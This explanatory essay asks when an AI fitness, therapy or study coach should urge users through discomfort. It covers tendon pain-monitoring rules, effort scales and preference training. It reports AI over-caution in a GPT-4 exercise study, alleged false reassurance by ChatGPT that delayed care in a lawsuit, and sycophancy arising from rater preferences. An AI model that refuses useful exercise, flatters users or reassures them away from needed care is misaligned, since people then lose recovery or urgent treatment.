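# When an AI coach should encourage users to persist through discomfort

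## What an AI coach is, and the two mistakes it can make

An AI coach is an AI system, usually a language model, that helps a person follow a plan of exercise, treatment or study over time. Most such plans have unpleasant stretches, and people often ask the coach during one whether they should continue. Physiotherapists, sports trainers, psychotherapists and teachers were answering that question long before language models existed, usually in person.

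Here are three requests of this kind. A runner with a sore Achilles tendon, the cord that joins the calf muscles to the heel, is doing slow heel raises that a physiotherapist prescribed. Halfway through the second set, the tendon hurts at 4 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable), and the runner asks whether to finish. A person with a strong fear of contamination is doing an exposure exercise, the part of a psychological treatment in which someone deliberately stays in contact with something they fear. This person has touched the door handle of a public toilet and agreed with a therapist not to wash for an hour, but after ten minutes wants to leave and wash. A student who has spent forty minutes on a proof and has two pages of failed attempts asks for the solution.

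In all of these cases, the discomfort may well be part of what helps. A tendon needs load to regain its strength. The fearful person has to stay without washing to find out that the dreaded illness does not follow. The student may learn something from looking for the missing step that they would not learn from reading it. *Productive discomfort* is pain, effort, fear or difficulty that accompanies a benefit and does no lasting harm at its present level. The level matters because the same heel raise can be useful at a pain level of 4 and damaging at 8.

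A *warning sign* is a symptom or pattern that makes harm likely enough to call for easing off, stopping or seeking care. If the runner felt a sudden snap behind the ankle and can no longer rise onto the toes, the tendon may have torn, and the runner needs to stop exercising and see a doctor that day. If the hand that touched the door handle is burning because a cleaner left something caustic on the metal, the person should rinse it at once, even if that breaks the rules of the exercise. A milder warning sign is the student staying up past two in the morning for a third night, trying the same failed idea again. A pattern can also be alarming when no single moment is. A score that has risen from 2 to 3 to 4 over successive weeks is more worrying than a 4 that has come down from 6.

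*Over-caution* means advising rest, avoidance, reassurance or professional help when carrying on would serve the person better. An over-cautious coach might tell the runner with ordinary pain of 4 out of 10 to rest until it has gone completely. It might reassure the person with contamination fears by estimating how few germs live on a door handle, or give the student a complete, well-explained proof. None of these replies sounds timid, and the proof would seem very helpful.

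*Harmful encouragement* means urging or approving persistence when the person should ease off or stop. A coach makes this mistake even if it only tells the runner who felt a snap, "you know your body best, carry on if you like." Tone is a poor guide to either mistake, since "you can finish this" may be good advice at a steady 4 and terrible advice after the snap.

### Why neither "always push" nor "always stop" is safe

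A fixed policy of always pushing users is risky. In Zucker's *Should AI Be Your Personal Trainer?* (2026), the physical therapist Katy Vieira warns that pushing too far too soon can be dangerous and undermine a patient's confidence. Vieira notes that some programmes have people back at three or four miles after an injury, whereas a clinic would follow a conservative mix of walking and running.

Language models have leaned toward "always stop," which looks safer. Zucker cites a 2023 study in the journal *Biology of Sport*, which found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, often put excessive safety ahead of the effect of the training. Keith Diaz, an exercise physiologist at Columbia University, says in the American Heart Association's *What's the best way to use AI in your workout?* that AI can be too cautious at times. This is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4 is several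 generations old and Diaz gives no figure for how often the excess caution occurs. But Vieira, who also warns against pushing too hard, says gentle pushing is the only way to get the body to adapt, so a coach that always told users to stop would prevent that adaptation.

Advice to rest can also do direct harm. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over advice from an older model, GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026) describes the allegations. Winters had dizziness and swings in blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly called the symptoms "not something dangerous", told him to stay in a recliner, and said he should be seriously concerned only after eight to ten more episodes. Winters delayed treatment for about six weeks and then suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot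 that blocks an artery in the lungs. According to an account of the suit on Webull, an investing platform, doctors linked the clot to his immobility. No court has yet tested these claims, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (2026) that ChatGPT is not designed to replace a healthcare provider.

If the allegations are true, the case fits harmful encouragement better than over-caution. Although the advice was to sit still, the replies approved of continuing to wait when Winters needed a doctor. Advice to rest is therefore not necessarily safe.

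Harm from pushing too hard is easier to trace to the coach than harm from over-caution. If a runner tears a tendon an hour after a coach urged another set, a lawyer can point to the injury, its date and the saved conversation. Over-caution rarely produces an event like that. The runner who rests at every twinge comes back weeks later with a weaker calf, hurts again sooner, and concludes that the tendon is bad. The person who leaves to wash feels relief within minutes, so the advice seems to have worked, but the fear is still there next time. The student follows the finished proof line by line, believes they have learned it, and discovers in an exam two months later that they haven't. None of them can trace the loss to the advice, because they can't see what would have happened if the coach had replied differently.

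Complaints, lawsuits and news stories will therefore tend to over-represent harmful encouragement. A developer who learns mainly from them will grow more cautious and hear little about the harm that caution does. The two mistakes may still not be equally serious in a given case, so a coach has to weigh how likely, severe and reversible each harm would be.

### The systems people use

Few people who use an AI coach have bought a product with that name, and many just ask a general chatbot. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 20% of American adults said they ever use chatbots for diet and fitness information, the same share as for medical advice, and 10% said they use them for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts diet and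 fitness use at 30% among adults under 30 and 7% among those 65 and over. "Ever use" includes people who have asked only once. A later Pew survey, from June, covers uses closer to the decision whether to persist through discomfort. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 25% of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

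Some chatbots now have a health mode. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that US users could connect medical records and data from Apple Health, the iPhone's store of activity and sleep measurements. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, though many of those questions concern lab results or appointments rather than coaching. The health mode also overlaps with the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI first tested a separate health space with a limited group, but over 70% of their health conversations took place outside it, so the company made the connected data available throughout ChatGPT.

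Wearable and fitness coaches are closer to the everyday sense of "coach". Google released its Health Coach worldwide in May 2026, for $9.99 a month, to people with a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch. The coach sets weekly targets and suggests what to do each day based on the user's readiness, progress and the weather. Its reception has been mixed at best. In late November, Stinson (2026) reported in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike The Most* that the coach puts off even devoted Fitbit users.

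ChatGPT has a tutoring mode for students, called study mode, which is supposed to guide them step by step. Ordinary ChatGPT tends to work as an "answer machine", a description that OpenAI's own team accepts, according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). So the student with the unfinished proof may get a hint or a full solution depending on which mode is on. At launch, study mode differed only in its custom system instructions, text that the developer adds to steer the model's replies, and OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* said this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes.

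### What the coach has to go on

In the simplest case, the coach has only a few typed sentences to go on. A runner who writes "My Achilles hurts, 4 out of 10" hasn't said exactly where it hurts, how it felt yesterday, whether the ankle is swollen, or whether they rate every pain a 4. A physiotherapist would press on the tendon and watch the runner do a heel raise. A good chatbot will ask about some of these things, but it has to rely on answers from someone who may be frightened, proud or in a hurry to finish.

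Sensors can give an AI coach some of the information it needs. Google's coach can draw on fitness and sleep measurements, nutrition and cycle tracking, local weather, medical records, and any injuries the user mentions during setup. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes what happens when a user asks whether exercise improves their sleep. The system checks that recent data exist, picks the right measurements, contrasts the relevant days, and compares the result with the user's own baseline and with population figures. This is an advantage over relying on what the user remembers, but it helps less with the three opening requests. A watch can detect a racing heart, but a hard interval, panic and some cardiac problems can all produce one. No measurement on Google's list shows how much a tendon hurts or whether a student is one step from the answer. OpenAI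 also warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, for instance when a medication stays on the list after the person has stopped taking it.

Cameras have begun to capture some of what a trainer sees. Zucker describes an experiment, published in February 2026, in which 216 people followed a 16-week resistance programme through an app that used MediaPipe Pose, Google software that estimates body position from a phone's camera. The app estimated movement with 97.2% accuracy, and participants' results were comparable to those of a programme led by human trainers. But the participants were young, healthy and mostly male students, and the experimenters cautioned that the software may miss the small shifts people make to protect a sore part of the body, which a physiotherapist would look for in the runner.

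Without such a camera, a chatbot cannot tell a clean squat from a dangerous one or notice that someone needs a break, as Laura Richardson, a kinesiologist at the University of Michigan, points out in the American Heart Association's article. Being unable to see the user also makes it hard to encourage them well. Zucker describes a runner named Michelle who was convinced she could not complete the last repetition of a bench press. Her trainer, who had been watching her, told her she could, and she did. A chatbot that received only her sentence, "I can't do another one", would have had to guess whether she could.

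Follow-up is often missing too. Before she hired the trainer, Michelle trained for a half-marathon on a plan from ChatGPT. She got results but eventually dropped the plan because it sat in a spreadsheet and nobody was watching. Google's coach sends prompts without being asked, but with a general chatbot the user usually has to come back and report. A runner whose tendon was much worse the next morning may never do so. Advice can also change from one conversation to the next. In the Winters suit, as described in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the chatbot at first told him to see a physician, but that advice disappeared from later conversations.

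### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict which words come next in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but gives it no settled way of answering a worried runner, so the developer uses preference training to give it one. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and people mark which they think is better. From many of these comparisons, a second model, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people would probably choose. The developer then gradually adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, and in some an AI model does part of the rating. All of these methods train the model to produce answers that the raters rate well.

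Much then depends on who the raters are and what they can see. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that paid annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide a model, while a project manager or client often chooses which values to favour. A rater comparing two replies to the runner sees only the text, not the state of the tendon six weeks later. The same procedure can produce either mistake, depending on the instructions and the raters. If the instructions stress avoiding medical risk, raters will tend to prefer "stop and see a professional". If the raters are users who want to hear that they are doing well, they will tend to prefer praise, which can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

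Developers also use ratings to check a finished coach, and they have brought in more experts for this. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic health scenarios and detailed rubrics, which list what a strong answer should do, including sending the person to care when necessary. For Google's coach, Patel and Thng report over a million human annotations and more than 100,000 hours of evaluation by generalists and specialists, which automatic raters then extend. A cardiologist or a sports scientist will catch errors that an ordinary user would reward. But an expert who grades a reply to the runner is predicting how the advice will affect the tendon, and checking that prediction would require following the runner for some weeks.

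## Pain during rehabilitation exercise

Many physiotherapists let patients exercise with some pain. A common rule, the *pain-monitoring model*, permits pain up to a set score, provided the pain settles in time and does not increase from week to week. Under this model, a runner whose Achilles tendon hurts at 4 out of 10 can finish the second set of heel raises. Whether to repeat the exercise the next day depends on how the tendon feels that morning.

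### Why a sore tendon may need load

How much something hurts depends on sleep, worry and earlier injuries as well as the state of the tissue. After months of pain, the nervous system can become so sensitive that ordinary movement hurts. *Should exercises be painful in the management of chronic musculoskeletal pain?* (Smith, Hendrick and colleagues, 2017) states flatly that pain does not correlate with tissue damage. This is a fair warning about the long-standing pain the review covers, but it goes too far for a fresh injury such as a broken ankle, which usually hurts a great deal.

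A low pain score can also mislead. Grävare Silbernagel (2006) found in a doctoral thesis that patients with Achilles tendinopathy (a painful tendon that bears load poorly, usually after overuse) had lost lower-leg function as well as being in pain. The pain can fade before calf strength and jumping ability return, so a runner who reports 0 may still not be ready to race.

Tendons consist largely of collagen, a tough protein that the body continually breaks down and replaces. After hard exercise, breakdown outpaces replacement for roughly the first 24 to 36 hours, then the tendon gains collagen until about three days after the session. The tendon needs loading to stimulate this rebuilding, but heavy loading every day may interrupt it. Rehabilitation programmes therefore aim for a load high enough to provoke adaptation, with lighter days in between.

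In *Pain-guided activity modification during treatment for patellar tendinopathy*, Sprague, Couppé and colleagues (2021) warn that complete rest reduces fitness and load tolerance, which could make a new injury more likely. According to *Autoregulation in Resistance Training for Lower Limb Tendinopathy*, people who believe that pain means damage may avoid activity and give up the exercises that would help them. This fear of movement is similar to the fears that exposure therapy treats.

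### The pain-monitoring model, step by step

The Swedish physiotherapist Roland Thomeé described the pain-monitoring system for pain around the kneecap in *A comprehensive treatment approach for patellofemoral pain syndrome in young women* (1997). He randomly assigned 40 patients aged 15 to 28 to train the thigh muscle either by tensing it without moving the joint or by working it while it lengthened. Twelve months later, 85% were playing sport without pain, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had used the pain-monitoring system, so the trial could not isolate its effect. Thomeé listed it as one possible cause of the improvement, alongside education, gradual training, adjusted activity and recovery over time.

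Under Thomeé's rule, as Sprague and colleagues restate it, pain should not exceed 5 out of 10 during or immediately after activity, and should return to its earlier level by the following morning. Clinicians often divide the scale into zones. *The effect on knee-joint load of instruction in analgesic use*, a trial protocol for people with knee osteoarthritis, calls pain up to 2 "safe", pain between 2 and 5 "acceptable" and anything above 5 "high risk".

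Grävare Silbernagel, Thomeé and others then adapted the model for the Achilles tendon. In that form it has four checks:

1. During the activity, pain may reach 5.
2. After the activity, pain may still reach 5.
3. By the next morning, the pain should have settled.
4. From one week to the next, neither pain nor stiffness should increase.

Published versions of the third check differ. Thomeé's version requires pain to return to its earlier level, while a looser version for the Achilles tendon allows a morning score of up to 5. The stricter version is safer for an AI coach. If someone normally wakes with pain at 1 and wakes at 5 after a run, the run was probably too much, but the looser version would allow it.

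A failed check normally leads to less load rather than complete rest. *Efficacy of heel lifts versus calf muscle eccentric exercise*, a protocol for an Achilles trial, tells participants to reduce an activity if it raises their pain above 5. In *Training load and pain response during progressive resistance training*, if the pain of people with hip osteoarthritis had not returned to its usual level by the day after a session, trainers lowered the weight at the next one. *Effectiveness of trigger point dry needling for plantar heel pain* applies the weekly check to the first steps out of bed, and participants do less if those steps hurt more than they did a week earlier.

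The limit of 5 is a convention. No experiment has shown that tissue starts to tear at 6, and people use the scale differently. *Painful considerations in exercise-management for rotator cuff related shoulder pain*, a review of exercise studies for the tendons around the shoulder joint, found that 14% of the studies set the limit at 3, 14% at 4, and only 7% at 5. Five studies relied entirely on what each patient could tolerate. Another allowed pain to rise three points above the patient's habitual level. That seems sensible for someone whose shoulder already hurts at 4 before the session, because a fixed limit of 5 would allow a rise of only one point.

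### Can a runner keep running?

In the best-known test of the model, *Continued sports activity, using a pain-monitoring model, during rehabilitation*, Silbernagel, Thomeé and colleagues (2007) examined whether people with Achilles tendinopathy have to give up their sport while they strengthen the tendon. They randomly divided 38 patients into two groups of 19. One group could continue running and jumping as long as they followed the model, while the other had to stop those activities for the first six weeks. Both did the same progressive strengthening programme.

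The main outcome was the VISA-A-S, a Swedish version of a questionnaire about Achilles pain and activity, on which 100 means no problems. Both groups started at an average of 57. After twelve months, the group that had continued sport averaged 85 and the group that had rested averaged 91. Both improvements were statistically significant, and their rates did not differ significantly. Silbernagel and colleagues concluded that they could not demonstrate any negative effects from continuing to run and jump.

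Their wording is careful, but that of later protocols is sometimes less so. *Efficacy of heel lifts versus calf muscle eccentric exercise*, for example, describes the approach as safe and its outcomes as comparable to those of complete rest. But failing to detect a difference is much weaker evidence than showing that two treatments are equivalent. The resting group finished 6 points higher. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, assuming that all 38 patients completed the final questionnaire, gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 point in favour of continued sport to 13 points in favour of rest. Sprague and colleagues put the smallest change that matters to patients at 13 points on the sister questionnaire for the patellar tendon, just below the kneecap. So the trial does not rule out a benefit from rest that some patients would notice.

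To demonstrate equivalence, researchers set a margin in advance and then show that the whole interval lies inside it. If the margin were 5 points and scores varied as much as they did here, a trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the treatments were identical.

The trial makes it unlikely that monitored running prevents recovery, since people who kept running still gained 28 points on average. It was well run for its size, with random allocation and assessors who did not know which group each patient was in. It did not test whether the strengthening exercises should hurt, because both groups followed the same programme.

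Sprague and colleagues made the same comparison in a pilot study of 15 people with patellar tendinopathy. Those allowed to stay active under the model completed 86% of their treatment, against 67% among those restricted to pain-free activity. With groups of nine and six, the difference could easily be due to chance. If a larger trial confirmed it, the difference would matter because people need to keep doing the exercises to benefit from them.

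### Does the exercise itself have to hurt?

Smith and colleagues found seven trials that compared exercises in which pain was acceptable or expected with pain-free exercises. The trials covered the back, shoulder, heel and Achilles tendon, in people who had been in pain for at least three months. To combine results from different pain scales, the reviewers expressed each one as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. About 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium, and a negative value favours painful exercise.

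| Follow-up | People (trials) | Difference in pain (95% interval) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 385 (6) | −0.28 (−0.49 to −0.08) | Low |
| 3 to 12 months | 173 (3) | −0.59 (−1.03 to −0.15) | Low |
| 12 months or more | 345 (5) | 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.41) | Very low |

The short-term benefit is small. In the back-pain trial, starting scores had a standard deviation of roughly 25 on a 100-point scale, so a difference of 0.28 would be about 7 points, or less than one point out of 10. The difference barely changed, to −0.27, when the reviewers left out the trials with the weakest data. The larger medium-term benefit became uncertain, because only one trial of 40 people remained and its interval ran from a large benefit to a modest disadvantage. After a year there was no sign of a difference.

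Even the short-term result may have little to do with pain. The groups assigned painful exercise generally lifted heavier loads, and in two of the trials the comparison group only stretched. None of the researchers recorded how much pain participants felt while exercising. Participants also knew which treatment they were getting, which can influence how they score their pain.

One of the shoulder trials shows how hard it is to separate the effect of allowing pain from the effect of the exercises themselves. It recruited 97 people who were waiting for surgery. Half did targeted strengthening with pain up to 5, and the others did general, pain-free movements of the arm and neck. When offered the choice at three months, 24% of the first group still wanted the operation, against 63% of the second, but the exercises differed in kind as well as in how much they hurt. *To allow or avoid pain during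 shoulder rehabilitation exercises*, the protocol for a Danish trial called PASE, describes a more direct comparison between pain of 3 to 5 and pain of 2 or less. But the group avoiding pain also spends the first six weeks on exercises that load the tendons much less.

More recent research gives more reason to doubt that pain is a useful target. *Clinical Management of Patellar Tendinopathy in Athletes* describes a 2025 trial by Hjortshoej in 36 male athletes. Half trained with heavy weights, and the others used only 30% of the most they could lift once, with a cuff restricting blood flow to keep the muscle working hard. Within twelve weeks, pain on a single-leg squat fell from 4.2 to 2.2 in the heavy group and from 3.9 to 2.2 in the light group. Like the 2007 Achilles trial, this one could not establish that the two treatments were equivalent. The same review describes a 2026 trial by Agergaard,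 in which 52 people did heavy training on either one or three days a week and improved by similar amounts. If one day a week is enough for some people, a coach has less reason to urge a sore person through an extra session.

The evidence that exercise is generally safe for people with chronic pain is stronger. *Exercise-Induced Hypoalgesia* cites a synthesis of 249 randomised trials, covering 24,486 people with chronic low back pain, in which adverse events were mostly brief flare-ups or muscle soreness. *The effect of exercise on clinical pain* (Singh, Miatke and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier reviews, also calls exercise safe and effective, and recommends "starting low and going slow". So a coach can reasonably tell someone that moderate pain during an exercise isn't necessarily a reason to stop. The evidence does not support telling them that the exercise works because it hurts,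 or that they should look for more pain.

### When the score should not decide

The pain-monitoring model relies on a prior diagnosis. The trials screened participants carefully. Sprague and colleagues excluded people who had had knee surgery in the previous six months or had another injury that limited their training. According to the trial's listing on Syfrah, PASE excluded anyone with a complete tear of the shoulder tendons, previous shoulder surgery or pain above 4 at rest. An AI coach often advises people whom nobody has examined, and for some of them a pain score of 3 does not mean that it is safe to continue exercising.

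**Suspected bone stress injury.** Repeated impact can weaken a bone until it cracks. The pain is usually in one spot that is sore to press, and it tends to build during a run, whereas tendon pain often eases as the tendon warms up. Later, the bone may ache at rest or at night. A runner who carries on because the pain is only 3 out of 10 can turn a small crack into a complete fracture. Groin or deep hip pain needs particular care because a fracture at the top of the thigh bone can require surgery. The runner should stop running and get an examination, which may include a scan.

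**Recent surgery or rupture.** After a repair, the surgeon's limits on movement and load depend on how far the tissue has healed, and they apply even when the pain score is low. Some surgical teams use the scale within those limits. *Pragmatic Home-Based Exercise after Total Hip Arthroplasty* accepts pain up to 5 during home exercise after a hip replacement, but the pain should decrease within 30 minutes. It tells patients to contact the hospital about increasing pain, swelling or wound problems. Someone who feels a snap behind the ankle, as in the opening section, needs to see a doctor that day even if the pain soon fades.

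**Neurological symptoms.** Numbness, pins and needles or new weakness may mean something is pressing on a nerve. A foot that has begun to drag is a warning sign regardless of how much pain the person feels. Back pain with numbness around the genitals or anus, or with new difficulty controlling the bladder or bowels, is an emergency because delaying treatment can make the nerve damage permanent.

**Night pain with fever or weight loss.** Many sore shoulders and hips hurt at night when the person lies on them, so night pain alone is weak evidence of anything serious. But constant night pain together with fever, unexplained weight loss or a history of cancer could come from an infection or a tumour, and adjusting the exercises would delay the diagnosis.

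**Swelling or giving way.** A knee that swells within hours of a twist may have a torn ligament, and one that buckles can cause a fall during the next exercise. Swelling in one calf, with warmth or tenderness, may be a sign of a blood clot and needs same-day medical advice. If the person also has chest pain or is short of breath, they need emergency care.

Painkillers can also make a pain score less useful. *One‐Year Follow‐Up of Clinical and Morphological Outcomes in Elite Athletes* reports that athletes were given the pain-monitoring model and advised not to use pain-relieving drugs routinely. If the runner took ibuprofen an hour before the heel raises, they may report a 4 for pain that would otherwise have been a 6.

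### Three weeks in a runner's diary

Suppose a physiotherapist has examined the runner from the opening section, diagnosed Achilles tendinopathy and found no warning signs. The runner normally rates their pain on waking as 2. They do heel raises every day, run twice a week and write down three scores for each run.

| Run | During | Just after | Next morning | What the runner does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
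| Week 1, Monday: 20 minutes, flat | 3 | 3 | 2 | Repeats the run |
| Week 1, Thursday: 20 minutes, flat | 4 | 3 | 2 | Tries a harder run |
| Week 2, Monday: 25 minutes, hilly | 4 | 5 | 4 | Waits, then cuts back |
| Week 2, Friday: 15 minutes, flat | 3 | 2 | 2 | Repeats the run |
| Week 3, Monday: 15 minutes, flat | 2 | 2 | 2 | Goes back to 20 minutes |
| Week 3, Thursday: 20 minutes, flat | 3 | 2 | 2 | Stays at 20 minutes for another week |

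Both runs in the first week pass. Thursday's pain score of 4 is higher than Monday's 3, but it is within the limit, and the pain has settled by Friday morning. If the runner had asked a coach halfway through whether to stop, "carry on, and tell me how it feels tomorrow" would have been a good answer.

The hilly run passes the first two checks, since pain ratings of 4 and 5 are both allowed. The problem appears on Tuesday morning, when the tendon pain is 4 instead of the usual 2. It falls to 3 on Wednesday and returns to 2 on Thursday. In the meantime, the runner does lighter heel raises and cycles instead of running. In measurements on a few volunteers, the force on the Achilles tendon was close to body weight during cycling and as high as twelve times body weight during running.

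How much to cut back is partly guesswork. *Efficacy of different load intensity and time-under-tension calf loading protocols*, an Achilles trial protocol, reduces a person's most intense activity by 20–50% if a test hop or calf raise causes pain above 5. The runner uses that range to shorten the run from 25 minutes to 15, a 40% cut, and also drops the hills. The failed run was both longer and steeper than the earlier ones, so the diary cannot show which change caused the trouble. It would be better to reintroduce the extra time and the hills separately.

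For the weekly check, the runner averages all seven morning scores. The week 1 scores are 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.7. The average rises to 2.4 in week 2 and returns to 1.7 in week 3. The runner also rates pain during the same 20-minute run at 3 on the last Thursday, down from 4 two weeks earlier. Under the looser version of the morning check, the hilly run would have passed both on the day and the next morning. Only the weekly average would have flagged it, and by then the runner might have run the hills again.

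Gradual worsening is easier to miss. If the same flat run had hurt at 3, then 4, then 5 on successive Mondays, and the tendon had always settled overnight, each run would have seemed acceptable on its own, but the rise from week to week would still be a reason to cut back. If the runner had reported in week 3 that the pain was still only 3 but had moved to one tender spot on the shin bone, the coach should no longer rely on the diary and should tell them to stop running until someone has examined it.

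### Pain scores in an app

An app can easily apply this rule by asking for a pain score before, during and after a session and again the next morning, comparing the scores with the limits, and adjusting the next session. Choosing the limits is harder because trial protocols differ widely, as two for people with knee osteoarthritis show. *Intermittent blood flow restriction with low-load resistance training for older adults* cuts the load by 20% as soon as pain exceeds 2 out of 10. *High-speed resistance training and balance training for people with knee osteoarthritis* reduces the load only when pain exceeds 7 or rises by three points. If pain then stays at 7 or above, the participant stops the exercise and tries it again at the next session. If the exercise has to stop a second time, the trial records an adverse event and the participant gives up that exercise.

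If someone's knee pain rises from 2 to 4 during a squat, an app built on the first protocol would therefore reduce the weight, while one built on the second would leave it unchanged, and both would be working correctly. Developers should say which rule they have chosen and for which patients, and a physiotherapist who knows the patient should be able to change it.

A language model, unlike a slider on a screen, can ask about the pain behind a score. Asking "Is it the same pain as last week, in the same place?" might reveal the tender shin bone. But a general chatbot that sets its own limits in each conversation could allow exercise at a pain score of 5 on Monday and advise against it at a 3 on Thursday. It would be more consistent for ordinary software to store the scores and apply the limits, and for the model to ask the questions and explain the result.

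Most of the safety evidence for pain-guided exercise comes from programmes with a clinician nearby, so it may not apply to an app used alone. Sprague and colleagues reported two adverse events, neither caused by the study's treatments. But they had screened 108 people to find 47 who were eligible. They also collected training diaries every week, and a physiotherapist supervised each participant at least once a fortnight. To claim that an app is as safe, its developer would need to follow users for months and count the injuries, including those of people who deleted the app after a flare-up.

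## Effort and strain in exercise

People usually expect to feel some effort when they exercise. A trained runner's legs burn during hard intervals even when the session is going to plan, and someone on their first jog in ten years may feel just as bad at half the speed. To answer "should I keep going?", a coach needs to know how hard the person is working compared with what they can sustain.

### Asking how hard it feels

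The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Borg devised the best-known scale of perceived exertion. It runs from 6, no exertion, to 20, the most a person can do, because ten times the rating roughly matches the heart rate of a healthy young adult. Other scales run from 0 to 10. In *How to Measure Physical Activity Intensity*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, sitting is 0, moderate exercise is 5 or 6, and vigorous exercise begins at 7 or 8.

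Effort ratings are easy to confuse. A 7 is close to rest on Borg's 6–20 scale but vigorous on a 0–10 scale, and a runner with a sore tendon might mean a pain score of 7. A coach should explain the scale ("from 0 for sitting still to 10 for everything you have") and ask about pain separately.

The same rating also means different things in different people. *Rating of Perceived Exertion* (Grummt, Hafermann and colleagues, 2024) analysed exercise tests from 6,311 people at a Berlin sports clinic. Each person cycled or ran in stages of increasing difficulty, giving a Borg rating and a drop of blood for measuring lactate at every stage. Working muscles release lactate faster as effort rises. Above a certain intensity, the second lactate threshold, it keeps building up and the person cannot continue for long. The median rating at that threshold was 15, but a quarter of people reached it at 14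 or below and a quarter at 16 or above. Ratings at a given lactate level were also higher in people whose tests had more stages.

Grummt and colleagues propose ratings of 12 to 14 for moderate exercise and 15 to 17 for vigorous exercise. The American College of Sports Medicine (ACSM) uses 12 to 13 and 14 to 17, so a rating of 14 is moderate in one scheme and vigorous in the other. A one-point difference is too small for a coach to base a decision on. A rise from 12 to 16 in two weeks on a runner's usual loop is more informative, because both ratings come from the same person on the same route.

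The talk test gauges exercise intensity without any numbers. According to CDC's *Measuring Physical Activity Intensity*, people doing moderate exercise can generally talk but not sing, and people doing vigorous exercise can say only a few words before pausing for breath. The test works because breathing speeds up disproportionately at the *ventilatory threshold*, which is usually close to the point where lactate first rises.

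The talk test matches the ventilatory threshold only roughly. *Application and Measurement Properties of the Talk Test in Cardiopulmonary Patients*, a review of ten studies with 414 participants, found that the last stage at which people could still speak comfortably correlated with the threshold. But two measures can correlate well and still disagree for an individual. In *Modified Talk Test*, a study of 19 people with overweight or obesity, the last comfortable stage and the ventilatory threshold were about 22 watts apart on average. The point at which they could no longer talk comfortably was a better marker, within about 3 watts of a second, higher ventilatory threshold. *Noninvasive assessment of the anaerobic threshold in endurance athletes* (Maffulli, Padulo and Oliva, 2026) also rates the test as very practical but coarse. The test is accurate enough for deciding whether a beginner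 should slow down, and a coach on a phone can run it by asking the user to say a full sentence aloud.

### Why hard exercise feels bad

Exercise psychologists measure pleasure separately from effort, using the Feeling Scale, which runs from −5 (very bad) to +5 (very good). Two people can both rate their effort at 15 while one rates their pleasure at +3 and the other at −3.

Panteleimon Ekkekakis, an exercise psychologist at Michigan State University, proposed the *dual-mode theory* in 2003 to explain such differences. Two kinds of influence affect how exercise feels. One is thought, such as a person's confidence that they can cope or their sense of why they are doing it. The other is the body's own signals, including heavy breathing and a pounding heart. The balance between them shifts as intensity rises:

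- Below the ventilatory threshold, the body's signals are mild, and most people feel fairly good.
- Between that threshold and the second one, people differ. Some enjoy the challenge and others dislike it, and what they think about the effort matters most here.
- Above the second threshold, the body's signals dominate and almost everyone feels worse.

If the theory is right, encouragement can help most in the middle range of intensity. "You've done this before" may change how a hard but sustainable run feels, but it will do little for someone already gasping. Music shows a similar pattern. *The BASES Expert Statement on Affective Responses to Exercise* (Jones, Ekkekakis and colleagues, 2024) reports that it improves how people feel during exercise in general, but it seems to help less at severe intensities.

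*The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* explains displeasure above the ventilatory threshold as an evolved warning that the body cannot maintain the effort without severe harm. That overstates the danger, since trained marathon runners spend more than two hours above their first threshold. Feeling bad at that intensity means the effort is demanding, and a healthy person who ignores the feeling usually ends up having to slow down.

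### Should a coach push a beginner?

A beginner can reach the ventilatory threshold on a brisk uphill walk, so a plan that seems gentle to a fit person may keep a beginner in the range where exercise is unpleasant. That matters if unpleasant exercise makes people give up.

Several experiments suggest that people exercise more when it feels better. Jones and colleagues describe one in which inactive, overweight adults were advised either to choose their own pace or to exercise at moderate intensity. Those who chose their own pace felt better during exercise, and feeling better was associated with more exercise over the next six months. In another, all participants followed the same programme, but one group got guidance suited to the intensity they preferred and could tolerate, and instructions that emphasised pleasure. That group attended 77% more sessions over eight weeks. Freedom to choose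 may matter less than the intensity people end up with, according to the meta-analysis *Differences in exercise intensity seems to influence the affective responses*.

*Examining whether affectively-charged motivations predict subsequent affective response during physical activity* reports a much-cited result from a treadmill study of 37 inactive adults. Each extra point on an 11-point feeling scale was associated with 38 more minutes of activity a week six months later, and 41 more after a year. These large differences may partly reflect fitness, because a fitter person finds the same treadmill speed easier and is also likely to be more active a year later.

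Fessler, Orsholits and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling the relationship between exercise‐induced affective responses and daily physical activity*, tested that possibility in 109 adults, most of them with chronic diseases. People who felt better at the end of a session did more moderate-to-vigorous activity over the following eight days, but this link was no longer significant after adjustment for body mass index and perceived exertion. The link with total activity, including light activity, remained significant. The study was smaller than planned and could have missed a modest effect. Fessler and colleagues also note that the association in the treadmill study weakened in the same way after adjustment for perceived exertion.

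The case for keeping beginners comfortable is reasonable but far from proven. The trials that changed how people exercised are better evidence than the correlations, though the attendance trial changed several things at once. I expect an extra session next week to be worth more to most beginners than five more hard minutes today, so a coach should normally let them slow down until they can talk.

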